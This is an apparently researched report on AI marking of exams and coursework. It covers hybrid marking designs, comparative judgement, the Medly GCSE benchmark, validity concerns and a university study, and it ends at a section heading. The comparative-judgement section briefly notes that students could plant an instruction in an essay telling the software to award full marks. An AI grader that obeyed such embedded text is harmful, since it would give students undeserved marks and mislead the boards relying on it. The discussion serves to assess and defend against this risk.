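If software replaced most examiners, teachers would lose the training that examining gives them. Williamson adds that the exam system would become more fragile. A board whose software failed in July would struggle to find and train thousands of examiners before results day.

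Automated marking could also fix standards in place. Williamson describes examiners as communities whose shared understanding of good work develops with their subjects, whereas a system trained on marked answers reproduces the standards in use when those answers were marked. A language model that works from a new mark scheme each year would avoid part of this problem. But people would still have to write the scheme and decide what a good answer looks like, and it is hard to see how they would learn to do so without marking.

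This argument would become stronger if software improved, because boards would have less reason to keep paying examiners. But it only requires enough people to keep marking for the expertise to survive, and they could mark a sample rather than every script. Boards could also run marking as professional development for teachers. Williamson doubts that this would last, since schools might give it a low priority and the funding could disappear after the initial enthusiasm. A regulator could reduce that risk by making boards maintain a minimum number of trained examiners.

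### Teaching to the machine

Students who know that software will mark their work may tailor their writing to it, for example by adopting a bland or flowery style that the program rewards but the mark scheme does not. Teachers already prepare students to please examiners, but software could make the problem worse, because a trick that works on a single program works on every script it marks. If a board used a publicly available model, students could practise on it at home as often as they liked.

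Williamson relays a warning from earlier research on automated scoring that students are very likely to change how they write once they know a program will mark them. Researchers usually test marking software on answers written for human examiners, so good results in trials may not last after an exam board adopts it. The board would have to keep checking the software's marking in later years.

This argument would fail if the software rewarded only what the mark scheme asks for, even in answers written to trick it, because students would then have nothing to exploit. Accurate software would still leave Bennett and Zhang's question about how students' writing is affected by knowing that their reader cannot understand it. Williamson thinks it would take years of monitoring to find out. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since students already write exam essays for a stranger who will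 never reply.

### What it would take to change the rule

Williamson accepts that there are good arguments for using AI-generated marks in high-stakes exams under the right conditions, but finds that current evidence does not support a general case for them. An exam board would need evidence for the particular qualification, its students and its types of question. This is easier to provide for an English language test that sets similar tasks every year than for a GCSE with new questions. Schneider and colleagues, whom she cites, recommend checking software again on each new exam. People would have to mark some of the answers every time, which the researchers admit would remove much of the saving.

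If the software really is better, students get worse marking during the wait for such evidence. RM, which is adding AI marking to its own platform, reports in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow. In England, convincing evidence would not be enough by itself, because Ofqual would also have to change its definition of an assessor.

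## The case for combining software and human markers

Ofqual, several exam boards and Jisc, the technology body for UK colleges and universities, argue that examiners and software can be used together. Ofqual's rules bar software from being the sole or primary marker, but Williamson writes that the regulator is "particularly supportive" of work on using AI to check the quality of marking. She also reports the usual argument for combining the two, which is that people assess everything a question is meant to test, while software applies its criteria more consistently. A board also needs less evidence for software that only checks marks than for software that awards them.

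The time saved by combining software and human markers depends on how much people still have to read. If a university has 1,000 essays and each takes ten minutes to mark, having one person mark each essay takes 167 hours of work, and having two people mark each takes 333.

| Design | Who gives the final mark | Human time as designed | Human time if people check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks human marks | The first marker, or a senior marker if the software flags the essay | 175 hours | 333 hours |
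| Software is a second marker | The first marker or an average if the marks are close, another person if not | 220 hours | 333 hours |
| Software marks first | The person who approves the mark | 33 hours | 167 hours |
| People and software compare pairs of essays | No individual; the combined judgements place each essay on a scale | 8 hours | 83 hours |

The table is based on the assumptions that people re-mark 5% of the essays in the first design and 32% in the second, and that approving a mark in the third takes two minutes. The last row is the least certain, and uses estimates from No More Marking, a company that sells this kind of assessment. The first two designs save time only where two people would otherwise mark every essay.

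### Software checks the examiners

An examiner marks each script, as now. Software then marks the same scripts, and the exam board compares the two sets of marks. If the two marks for a script differ widely, a senior examiner reviews the script. If an examiner's marks are consistently higher or consistently lower than the software's, the board can investigate and retrain the examiner. The examiner's mark stands unless a senior examiner changes it.

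The seeds boards use now are a small share of what an examiner marks. Software could compare its own mark with the examiner's on every script, and it would not have to be very accurate to find a harsh examiner. Suppose the gap between the two marks typically varies by 5 marks from script to script. Averaged over 230 scripts, most of that variation cancels out, leaving an uncertainty of about a third of a mark (5 ÷ √230). An examiner who is two marks harsher than their colleagues would stand out. If the software were three marks too generous to everyone, all the examiners would look harsh, but the same one would still be two marks below the rest.

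The comparison is less reliable when examiners mark scripts from different kinds of student. If the software is too generous to one group and an examiner marks many of that group's scripts, the board could mistake the software's error for the examiner's. A large gap between the two marks on a single script is also ambiguous, because either mark could be wrong.

AQA has been interested in this design for several years. Schools Week's *Only public confidence stopping us from using AI in marking, says AQA* quoted its chief executive, Colin Hughes, in 2023 as saying that "we could use AI pretty much tomorrow morning to mark markers", and that public confidence was the only obstacle. The following May, Tes (2024) reported that AQA would use that summer's GCSE and A-level data to test how closely AI marks matched those of senior markers. The board hoped to find and correct "any aberrancy in the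 marking of particular individuals", and expected to apply the method to subjects with tens of thousands of entries. AQA does not appear to have published the results, so the trial provides no public evidence of how well the method works.

Examiners would still mark every script under this design, so the board would need just as many of them. The design would improve marking for a small extra cost, and might also reduce the work of the senior examiners who prepare seeds. If senior examiners also re-marked the scripts that the software had not flagged, the board would be paying for full double marking.

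### Software as an independent second marker

A person and a program can mark the same work independently. If the marks are close, the person's mark may stand, or the university or exam board may average the two. If they are far apart, another person reads the work and decides. Software used as a second marker can directly affect the result, unlike software that only monitors examiners.

Averaging helps most when the two markers make unrelated mistakes. If each is typically out by 5 marks and their errors are independent, the average is typically out by about 3.5. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 4.3. If they always make the same error, averaging does not reduce it. Comparing the marks would not reveal a shared error either, because the marks would agree, as they might when the lecturer and the software both mark an essay down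 for clumsy prose.

The saving depends on how big a gap between the two marks the university will tolerate. Suppose the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 marks out of 100. If another person reads only the essays with a gap of more than 10 marks, they read about 5% of them. With a limit of 5 marks they read 32%, and with a limit of 2 marks, 69%. A strict limit catches more errors but brings back most of the second marking that the software was supposed to replace.

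Independent researchers see some promise in using software this way. The University of Cambridge (2026) describes a report from OpRaise, a project led by the psychologist Deborah Talmi, which suggests that AI could act as a "second pair of eyes" on undergraduate work. Large gaps between AI and human marks could show which assignments another person should read. The team found AI too shallow and inconsistent to grade the work alone and wants a person to decide every final mark. OpRaise also found that AI and human marks differed most on the best and weakest work, so this work would be the most likely to be read again. This could be useful only if the second reader does not assume that the software has found a mistake. Williamson likewise warns that reviewers need the confidence to weigh the likely faults of both marks.

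Queen Mary University of London's website describes a pilot of "shadow marking", in which educators and the EduMark AI tool marked the same anonymised work at the same time. This is a sensible way to test software, because educators cannot be influenced by marks they have not seen. But the account comes from the project itself, and the educators who took part judged the time savings.

Using software as the second marker, which Fox and colleagues also favour, would save the most on university courses where two lecturers mark everything. GCSE scripts usually get only one human mark, so an exam board would have to pay extra people to settle disagreements between the software and the marker.

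### Software marks first and a person approves

The software proposes a mark, usually with feedback. A teacher, lecturer or examiner then accepts or changes the mark and takes responsibility for the result. This design offers the largest saving for essays marked in the ordinary way.

Having a person review the software's marks saves time only if reviewing a piece is quicker than marking it from scratch. A person deciding whether an essay deserves 58 or 64 still has to read it, which is most of the work. Williamson's entry for the design in which a person reviews every response begins "No efficiency gain". She adds that reviewers may anchor on the proposed mark or approve it uncritically. Even a five-minute check of each of England's 17 million exam scripts would take about 1.4 million hours, or about 19 hours for each of the 73,000 examiner contracts.

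Checking a sample is cheaper but leaves most errors in place. If software gets 20 of 1,000 marks badly wrong and a person checks 100 scripts at random, they should expect to find about two of the 20. That can show there is a problem, but somebody still has to find the other 18. A board could instead send people the answers on which the software reports low confidence. Williamson cautions that AI systems' confidence scores do not necessarily reflect their accuracy. He also warns that having people mark some students' answers and software mark others could be unfair, because the two may apply slightly different criteria.

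Jisc ran a pilot of AI marking tools from September 2025 to August 2026 and required human oversight throughout. *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (Jisc, 2025) lists 14 colleges and 21 universities trying one of three tools, Graide, Keath or TeacherMatic. Jisc later put the total at 38 institutions. Some used the tools on current students' work and others on old submissions.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that the AI's feedback could steer educators, and that checking could shrink to a quick look before clicking "next". Jisc's explanation is that institutions had adopted the tools to reduce work, and if staff had to check everything thoroughly, "what is the purpose of using AI at all?" Participants also said that setting up the tools and learning to use them took effort. These findings come from group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations,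 so they are better evidence of what staff experienced than of how much time they saved.

The pilot's most promising approach was for the educator to read the work and make notes before seeing any AI output. The software then checks the work against the criteria and drafts detailed feedback, which the educator corrects. Jisc calls this "dual marking", although the main benefit is in writing feedback. Suppose a lecturer spends six of the ten minutes reading and deciding on a mark, and four writing comments. If correcting a draft takes two minutes, the lecturer saves two minutes per essay. That is 33 hours on 1,000 essays, but only 80 minutes on a module with 40 students, and learning the software could easily take that long. In *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), Tom Moule, who runs the pilot, told Times Higher Education that staff might get richer and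 faster feedback instead of a time saving, or "do more with the same".

Graide works differently from the other tools. According to Jisc, it looks for similarities between new work and work the educator has already commented on, rather than using a language model, and then suggests the same comments. The educator checks whether the suggestions match their earlier judgements. This should save the most time when many students make the same mistake, as in a maths problem, and less when every essay makes a different argument.

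Jisc recommends starting with formative work, which does not count towards a final result. Some institutions worried that the tools gave slightly different outputs when run twice on the same work. Jisc replied that educators vary too and that moderation can smooth out the differences. But moderators often read only a sample, so this argument is stronger for practice essays than for marks that count towards a degree. AI use outside the pilot is less controlled. In *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, Daka (2026) found a patchwork of uses at Imperial College London and apparently no firm guidance on how far lecturers could use AI in assessment.

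Schools and colleges have similar reasons to start with low-stakes work. In June 2025, the Department for Education told teachers in England that they could use AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, if they checked the results. Mock exams are an obvious next step. Smith argues in *Opening the Black Box* that students resitting GCSEs in further education colleges can wait weeks for feedback on their mocks, by which time it is of little use. He wants AI to provide it quickly while teachers set the criteria and standardise the judgements. His article is an opinion piece that refers only generally to early pilots, but a wrong mark on a mock does less harm than one on the real exam, particularly if the teacher goes through the paper with the class. However, as Ofqual pointed out in Tes, teachers learn what their students understand by reading their work, and they would lose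 some of this if they didn't read the scripts themselves.

Using AI to mark coursework is more contentious because coursework counts towards the qualification. In November 2026, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, defended guidance that lets teachers use AI chatbots to help mark it. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports the council's condition that AI must never be the "sole or primary" means of marking. The word "primary" may matter more than "sole". If a teacher spends two minutes approving a chatbot's mark, the chatbot is technically not the sole marker, but it is hard to call the teacher the primary one. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, objected that nobody had shown that general chatbots mark fairly or accurately, and that teachers had no training in marking with them.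 The education secretary, Lucy Powell, had earlier told Parliament that she did not believe AI had a place in marking students' work.

Vocational awarding bodies are also keen on AI-assisted marking. In a survey by the awarding body NCFE, Ufi VocTech Trust and the Federation of Awarding Bodies, over 60% of respondents called it a priority. The three organisations present the results in FE News' *Digital Assessment*, where they still ask where AI improves efficiency once the time for human review is included.

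The largest claimed savings come from Sainaptic, a developer whose software assesses written evidence against set criteria and leaves the final decision to an assessor. It reports cutting marking time by up to 95%, and re-marking by 97% for one client. Both figures appear in FE News' *Making assessment faster and more consistent with responsible AI*, an article by Ufi Ventures, which had just invested in the company. If an answer used to take ten minutes to mark, a 95% cut leaves the assessor 30 seconds, which may be enough to check a short factual answer but not a long one. In *AI in Assessment*, Sainaptic's co-founder, Ravindran, warns that adding a reviewer at the end of an automated process can give "a false sense of assurance".

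### Teachers and software compare scripts

In comparative judgement, judges do not give marks. A judge reads two scripts, chooses the better one and moves on to another pair. After many such choices by several judges, a statistical model places all the scripts on one scale. In the usual model, if script A has the value a and script B the value b, then:

Chance that a judge prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

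Two scripts with the same value each have a 50% chance of winning. A script one point higher has a 73% chance, and a script two points higher has an 88% chance. The computer calculates the values that best fit all the choices. People then have to decide where on the scale each grade begins.

No More Marking ran assessments like this with human judges for years before adding language models. It first asked the models to mark each piece of writing against written criteria. Its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* calls the results "underwhelming" because, even when overall agreement was good, the models made large errors that the company could not explain. It now has the models make thousands of comparisons and uses human judgements to check the resulting scale. Its *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that the company has assessed more than 200,000 pieces of writing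 this way and completed its first national history assessment.

No More Marking recommends that software make 90% of the judgements and people 10%, which it says is enough for people to see every script twice. That implies about 20 comparisons per script, 18 by software and two by people. Thirty essays would need 300 comparisons, 30 of them by people. The company estimates that a teacher who needs two hours to mark 30 essays against set criteria would need one hour to judge them without AI and six minutes with it.

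Those six minutes give the teacher 12 seconds per comparison to read two essays and choose between them. A teacher might manage that with two short pieces of very different quality, but not with two full GCSE essays. The company points out that only one person usually sees each script in ordinary marking, but seeing a script twice for a few seconds is not the same as reading it once. If people made all 300 comparisons, the time would rise to an hour. On the company's figures, that is still half the time of ordinary marking, so some of the saving comes from comparing scripts rather than from AI.

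No More Marking, the software's developer, says its AI agrees with human judges on 80% to 85% of comparisons. That figure means little unless we know how often two teachers agree on the same pairs, and how many of the pairs are close, since most judges will agree when one script is much better. High agreement could also hide a bias. If the software tended to favour longer essays, it would often agree with teachers, because longer essays are often better. But it would be unfair to a student who wrote a short, excellent essay, and two human judgements could only partly offset 18 from the software.

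A student could also try to trick the software, for instance by including an instruction to give the essay full marks. No More Marking relies on the human judges to notice such tricks. They would probably spot an instruction that blatant, but a style of writing that earns higher marks from the software would be much harder to spot in a few seconds.

Comparative judgement suits whole pieces of writing better than physics questions with a list of points that earn marks. It also gives students less information if they dispute a result, because a position on a scale does not show which criterion they failed to meet. To use it for a GCSE, an exam board would have to persuade Ofqual that teachers who made one in ten of the comparisons had marked the work.

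## Does software that agrees with examiners mark correctly? Evidence from GCSE answers

How much marking software needs to be checked depends on how well it marks. The most detailed public evidence on GCSE-style answers is the Medly AI test by Fox and colleagues, in which the best models agreed with examiners more closely than two examiners agreed with each other. The models may identify good work better than a typical examiner does, or models and examiners may reward the same irrelevant features. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

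### What Medly tested

The benchmark contains 32,534 answers to 328 questions from mock exams that Medly AI produced. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. Of the answers, 899 are in English language, 6,013 in maths and 25,622 across biology, chemistry and physics. The maths and science papers are all Higher tier, the harder of the two versions of those GCSEs.

Each model received the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer and a one-line instruction to mark it, and had to return a whole number. If the answer included handwriting, the model also received an image of it. The researchers used the same instruction for everything from a two-mark question on highest common factors to a 40-mark story. They gave the models no marked examples and switched off step-by-step reasoning, except in Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they could only reduce it. A better prompt or more reasoning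 might improve the results.

The researchers calculated QWK for each question and averaged the results, counting a six-mark question six times as heavily as a one-mark question. A model's score is the average of its QWKs with the two examiners.

| Subject | Best model | Model with an examiner | Examiner with examiner | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
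| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

(The science figures appear to differ by 0.05 only because of rounding.) The advantage is clear in English and science, but in maths it could be close to zero. Fox and colleagues estimated these intervals for the difference itself, by repeatedly drawing new samples of questions. This is better than just checking whether a model's score is higher than a human's. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) makes that simpler comparison and warns that it is not a significance test, because it ignores the uncertainty in the model's score.

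Most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance, and larger models did not mark more consistently than smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 in English, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did better than it in maths and science, both at a fraction of the price. All the models are cheap enough that an exam board would have little reason to accept worse marking to save on computing costs.

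In English, the models differed more clearly in harshness, measured against the average of the two examiners' marks. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest. Grade boundaries would correct for most of a single model's harshness, but a student could lose marks unfairly if a board switched to a harsher model halfway through marking. An average close to neutral can also hide compression, because marks that are too high for weak answers cancel out marks that are too low for strong ones.

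### What it means to beat a second examiner

Suppose a story deserves 20 marks out of 40. Two examiners, Anna and Ben, give it 23 and 17, so they are six marks apart. A program that gives it 20 is only three marks from each of them. Both examiners' errors contribute to the gap between their marks, but only one examiner's error, along with the program's own, contributes to the gap between the program and that examiner. If the errors are unrelated, a program whose errors are smaller than the examiners' will agree with them better than they agree with each other.

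Software can therefore exceed the level of agreement between examiners, although researchers sometimes treat that level as the limit. *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), which tested GPT-4 on school pupils' short answers, describes agreement between experts as effectively the ceiling. GPT-4 scored 0.70, compared with 0.75 between people, on a version of kappa that does not give extra weight to large gaps between marks.

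The score of a marker who never made a mistake can be estimated from the examiners' agreement. Assume that an examiner's mark is the mark the answer deserves plus a random error, and scale the marks so that their variance is 1. If the QWK between two examiners is r, then r of the variance comes from real differences between answers, and 1 − r comes from the examiner's errors. The error-free marker's marks have a variance of r. On the same answer, this marker and an examiner differ only by the examiner's error, so the average squared gap is 1 − r. Comparing every mark from one with every mark from the other gives an average squared gap of 1 + r, the sum of the two variances. Putting these into the formula for QWK gives:

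QWK of an error-free marker with an examiner = 1 − (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r) = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

An error-free marker would therefore score about 0.79 in English, 0.91 in maths and 0.82 in science. The best models scored 0.75, 0.86 and 0.74, so they beat a second examiner but fell short of perfect marking. The shortfall is least certain in English, where the top of the interval just reaches 0.79.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the size of the models' errors. If a model's errors have variance v and are unrelated to the examiners' errors, its expected score is 2r ÷ (1 + r + v). On this basis, the best model's typical error was about half the size of an examiner's in English, three-quarters in science and 85% in maths. If those figures were right, they would strongly support using software, especially for essays.

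These estimates assume that the two examiners are equally accurate and equally harsh, and that their errors are unrelated to each other and to the quality of the answer. The last assumption cannot be strictly true of a one-mark question, because an error can only raise the mark of an answer that deserves 0 or lower the mark of one that deserves 1. The estimates are therefore rougher for maths and science, which have many short questions. They are also slightly too high, because the formula should be applied to each question before averaging.

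The most important assumption is that examiners make unrelated errors. Research on double marking partly tests this, because 2r ÷ (1 + r) is also the expected reliability of the average of two independent markers. If r is 0.65, adding a second marker should raise reliability to 0.79. *Review of double marking research*, which covers studies up to 2014, found strong evidence in studies from the 1940s to the 1980s that double marking is more reliable than single marking. The few later studies found only a slight improvement. This might be because examiners now agree more closely, or because second markers tend to repeat the first marker's mistakes.

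### Why agreement is different from validity

A mark is valid if it reflects what the question is meant to test. Two examiners can agree on a mark that is not valid. If both reward longer answers when the mark scheme does not, their agreement goes up, and the calculation above counts the extra credit as part of what the answer deserves.

Suppose that essay quality accounts for 50% of the variance in English examiners' marks, a shared liking for long essays for 15%, and each examiner's own random errors for 35%. For simplicity, suppose also that length is unrelated to quality. Two examiners would have a QWK of 0.65, as they did in Medly's test. A marker who judged quality perfectly and ignored length would score only 0.67 with them, while one who judged quality perfectly but shared their liking for length would score 0.79. GPT-5.5's score of 0.75 would therefore be higher than that of the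 marker who ignored length and marked every essay correctly.

Even a program that only counted words could agree closely with examiners. If its marks had the same average and spread as theirs, its QWK would equal the correlation between length and marks. On a question where that correlation was 0.7, the program would have a higher QWK than a second examiner who scored 0.65. A program that rewarded fluency could also score well, since examiners may find it hard to give a low mark to a well-written answer with little in it. Language models may well share that weakness. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes models that rewarded style over substance in essays from three UK universities.

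An admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, copied the prejudices of the school's selectors. Medly's models were not trained on these examiners' marks, so they are less likely to have copied the examiners' faults directly, but they could still have picked up similar biases from their original training text.

Williamson distinguishes four claims that a developer might make about marking software: that it predicts the mark an examiner would give, complements the examiner by judging some things better and others worse, replicates human marking with all its faults, or improves on human marking. She explains that agreement alone supports only the claim about prediction. She cites Dorsey and colleagues' point that people and machines can produce highly correlated marks based on different features of the work. Medly's benchmark is good evidence that language models can predict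 examiners' marks, but it does not test whether they do so by recognising what the mark scheme rewards.

A supporter of automated marking could reply that the only correct mark for an essay is the one experts would agree on. The research Williamson draws on gives this some support. Baird and Black describe marking in subjects such as English as based on values, which examiners take from their discipline, their teaching experience and the wider culture. If the experts' shared judgement is the standard, software that predicts it better than a single examiner does gives students what they were promised.

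This defence is reasonable when examiners are choosing between legitimate marks, but their shared judgement can still conflict with the mark scheme. A scheme for creative writing might reward organisation, vocabulary and accurate spelling, but not length. If every examiner gave extra marks for length, they would all be wrong by the standard they had agreed to apply, and so would software that predicted their marks perfectly.

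Agreement with examiners still matters, and the ETS guidance that Williamson summarises treats it as by far the most important evidence that software is marking the right things. If the software's marks were far from the examiners', that would need a very good explanation. But the case for the software can hardly be stronger than the case for the human marks used to test it. Bennett and Zhang, whom she also cites, would treat software and human marks as interchangeable if the human marking were fully validated and the software agreed with it almost perfectly, but they think this is unlikely in practice.

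### How far the results can be trusted

Medly AI has a commercial interest in the results, since it could sell automated marking based on these models. Its staff chose the questions, the prompt and the method of analysis. They tested other companies' models, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over another, but they had reason to want the models as a group to do well. They have released part of the data, so other researchers can check some of the work.

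The advantage is largest in English, where the evidence is weakest. The English result rests on eight questions, with an average of about 112 answers each, so two questions that happened to suit language models could shift the average substantially. The researchers acknowledge that the English scores are noisy, but their interval of 0.04 to 0.14 is probably still too narrow, because their method of calculating it works poorly with so few questions. A GCSE board needs to know how the models would handle a new question, and collecting more answers to the same eight would do little to show that.

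The table also makes the models look better than they are, because it shows only the best one in each subject, and Fox and colleagues chose it using the same answers on which they report its score. Suppose ten models mark equally well, and chance independently moves each one's score by about 0.02. The highest score will on average be about 0.03 too high, which is more than the whole advantage in maths. The researchers could have avoided this by choosing the best model on half the questions and testing it on the other half. Selection makes the exact size of the advantage unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, since most of the models reached the examiners' level in maths and science, and so did models of all sizes in English.

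The answers differ from real GCSE scripts as well. Only 15% included any handwriting, which students wrote on a screen while the software recorded each stroke. About 44% of the maths answers included handwriting, against 9% in science and none in English. The models did well with handwritten maths in this test, but that is little evidence of how well they would mark a faint scan of a paper script or a three-page handwritten essay full of crossings-out. The questions were imitations of GCSE questions, and students may write differently in a mock on a company's website than in an exam that affects their future.

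The examiners may not have been working under normal conditions either. The paper describes them as qualified but does not mention the training, seeding and supervision that exam boards use in live marking. Examiners under those controls might agree with each other more closely than Medly's did. That would set a higher standard for a model to beat, although a good model would also agree more closely with their marks.

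Two examiners per answer is also too few. If they give 17 and 23, nobody can tell whether one of them is badly wrong or both are slightly wrong, because the benchmark has no definitive marks. Fox and colleagues accept that two examiners cannot represent examiners in general.

Finally, the results are for separate questions, so they cannot show whether a model's errors build up across one student's paper. Fox and colleagues do not report totals, grades, or how often a model gave the same answer a different mark when rerun.

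### Independent tests on GCSE answers

Little independent evidence exists to compare with Medly's. The closest is AQA research that compared AI marks with senior examiners' marks on answers to past exam questions. Tes reported in 2024 that the two matched on 80% of short GCSE biology answers, including those to questions worth three and four marks, and on 65% of longer answers worth six marks.

AQA's test rightly compared the software with a senior examiner, but its figures are difficult to interpret. An exact match is more likely by chance when fewer marks are available, so some of the fall from 80% to 65% would be likely even if the software judged both types of answer equally well. The 65% is within the range that published studies have found for pairs of human examiners, but those studies used different questions. The figures do not include how often an ordinary AQA examiner would have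 matched the senior examiner on the same biology answers. AQA told Tes that it did not yet know whether its method was robust.

AQA has also worked with Imperial College London on GCSE English. In *Exploring the feasibility of using Generative AI to emulate teacher feedback*, Tupling, Howarth and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a language model could give students useful comments on their work. A model might write helpful comments and still give the wrong mark, so this study cannot replace a marking trial. The much larger assessments by No More Marking cannot replace one either, because the company is also testing its own product and does not use a mark scheme.

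Ofqual planned a better test several years before Medly's. *Exploring the potential use of AI in marking* (2020) describes a competition based on about 3,000 students' answers to one GCSE English language essay question. The most senior markers would mark every essay, and each essay would get several marks so that one person's error would not decide the result. Competitors would train their systems on some of the essays, and Ofqual would test the systems on others whose marks the competitors had not seen. Ofqual intended to use the results to study AI as a second marker and as a way of monitoring examiners.

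Ofqual does not appear to have published the results. Tes' *GCSEs* reported that Jo Saxton, then chief regulator, said AI was not "anywhere near as accurate as human marking". She left the post before any of the models in Medly's test existed, so her comment cannot establish how well they mark.

### The trial that would settle the question

Ofqual's plan is a good starting point for a decisive trial. Several senior examiners would mark each script without seeing anyone else's marks, and their average would be the standard. Even if agreement between individual senior examiners were only 0.65, agreement between the averages of two groups of five would be about 0.90. An organisation with no financial interest in the outcome would run the trial and publish everything.

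The trial should use complete scripts from a real GCSE series, in the students' own handwriting and from both tiers. Researchers could then compare total marks and grades as well as marks for single questions. Prompted language models need no training on marked answers, so the trial could cover many more questions than Ofqual's competition did. For example, it could use 150 scripts from each of 20 papers, or 3,000 in total. If five senior examiners marked each script, that would add 15,000 markings, equivalent to about 65 ordinary examining contracts out of the 73,000 that boards use in a summer.

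The boards would already have the ordinary examiners' marks from the live series. The software's developers would have to fix the model, the prompt and the settings before seeing any of the scripts, and the software would then mark the same scripts several times. The researchers would mainly compare how often the software and the ordinary examiner each gave the grade corresponding to the senior examiners' average mark. They should also publish the errors for different groups of students and for weak and strong scripts.

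Even then, the software and the senior examiners might share the same faults. To test this, the researchers could alter copies of some answers, for example by adding sentences that repeat earlier points or by rewriting a clumsy science answer in fluent prose without changing its content. If the mark scheme gives no credit for the change, the mark should stay the same. Different examiners would mark the original and the altered copy, so that nobody recognised an answer they had already seen.

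If the software did better than ordinary examiners on grades and gave the altered copies the same marks as the originals, there would be a strong case that it marked those GCSEs better than they did. If its marks rose with every added sentence, its agreement with examiners would come partly from rewarding length. The examiners' marks might rise too, in which case the boards would need to fix their human marking before using it to judge any software.

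## Are software's errors worse than examiners' errors? Evidence from university coursework, bias studies and gaming

Software and examiners could be wrong by the same amount on average and still do different amounts of harm, depending on which students the errors affect and whether an exam board or university can correct them afterwards.

### How each kind of error changes grades

Suppose 500,000 students take an exam, their marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and a grade boundary lies at the average mark. About 13,300 students will be on each mark near the boundary. If software gives everyone two marks too few, about 26,600 students who should have got the grade will miss it.

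Now suppose examiners mark the exam instead. They are not harsh on average, but each student's total has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 marks. If the boundary is at the average mark, arctan(3 ÷ 15) ÷ π, or 6.3%, of students end up on the wrong side of it. That is about 31,400 students, of whom half miss a grade they deserved and the rest get a grade they didn't deserve.

In this example the examiners produce more wrong grades, and theirs are harder to correct. The board can offset the software's harshness by lowering the grade boundary two marks, but moving the boundary can't correct the examiners' random errors, because students on the same mark may have been marked too high or too low by different amounts.

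Moving the boundary doesn't work if the software is harsh on only some students. Suppose it takes two marks off one student in five, spread evenly across the ability range. About 5,300 of those 100,000 students miss a grade they should have got. The board can restore the overall pass rate by lowering the boundary by 0.4 of a mark, but the affected students are still 1.6 marks worse off, and about 4,300 of them still miss the grade. About 4,300 other students now get a grade they would otherwise have missed. The correction makes the pass rate look normal but raises the number of wrong grades from about 5,300 to about 8,500.

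Even when marking is uniformly harsh, universities have less room to correct it, because a first starts at 70 whoever marks the work. They would have to change the marks rather than the grade boundary.

### A test on 761 psychology assignments

The best UK evidence on how software marks coursework comes from Corsi and colleagues, whose team includes Deborah Talmi of OpRaise. They collected 761 undergraduate psychology assignments that lecturers at the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham had already marked for students' degrees. The Cambridge assignments were exam essays, and the rest were mostly coursework, including research reports and case studies. Three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, marked all the assignments.

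The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices:

- The prompt gave no marking criteria, a short description of each degree class, or the university's full criteria.
- It gave no information about the usual spread of marks, the share of work in each degree class, or that share plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
- It asked for a mark directly, told the model to consider each criterion first, or told it to pick a degree class before a mark.

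They used 153 assignments to find the prompt that gave each model the smallest errors, then tested the models on the other 608. This avoids the weakness in the Medly GCSE benchmark, where the researchers picked the best model and reported its score on the same answers.

Each model did best with a different prompt. The choice mattered most for Gemini, whose typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks. Gemini's average error was 1.26 marks larger with the full marking criteria than with none, and the full criteria did not help the other two models either. This is surprising because the technology's main attraction is that it can apply a mark scheme without training.

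The researchers also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to those that had been more accurate at that university. In the table, the best QWK is the highest that any model or combination achieved, and the other results are for this weighted average.

| University | Best QWK | Average gap from the lecturer's mark | Same degree class as the lecturer | Typical error | Typical error if every assignment got the average mark |
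|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.616 | 5.2 marks | 63% | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 0.420 | 5.2 marks | 53% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Met | 0.345 | 8.3 marks | 35% | 10.5 | 11.2 |

(Typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than the average gap does.)

At Nottingham and Manchester Met, the software's typical error was only slightly smaller than that of a marker who gave every assignment the average mark. However, this measure favours markers who stay close to the average. If two lecturers marked the Manchester Met work with the same spread of marks and a correlation of 0.6, which is within the range that older studies found, they would typically differ by 10 marks, compared with the software's 10.5. The two lecturers would still agree much more closely about which work was better than the software and the lecturers did. The correlation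 between the software's ranking of the assignments and the lecturers' was 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Met. Cambridge's figure is normal for two human markers, and the other two are near or below the bottom of the range in the older studies.

Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Met. Among work that lecturers had put in the 60s, the software was out by 2.4 marks on average at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Met. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the lecturers' consistency, and the study cannot separate them. A university that adopted software because it had worked at Cambridge could have found it much less accurate.

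The test has other limits. Students volunteered their work, so it may not be typical of their year. The prompts contained no examples of marked work, although such examples have improved software's marking in some other studies. The researchers left them out because lecturers who try these tools usually do the same, and because a model given local examples partly copies local marking. The results apply only to psychology and to models available in March 2026.

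### Weak work marked up, strong work marked down

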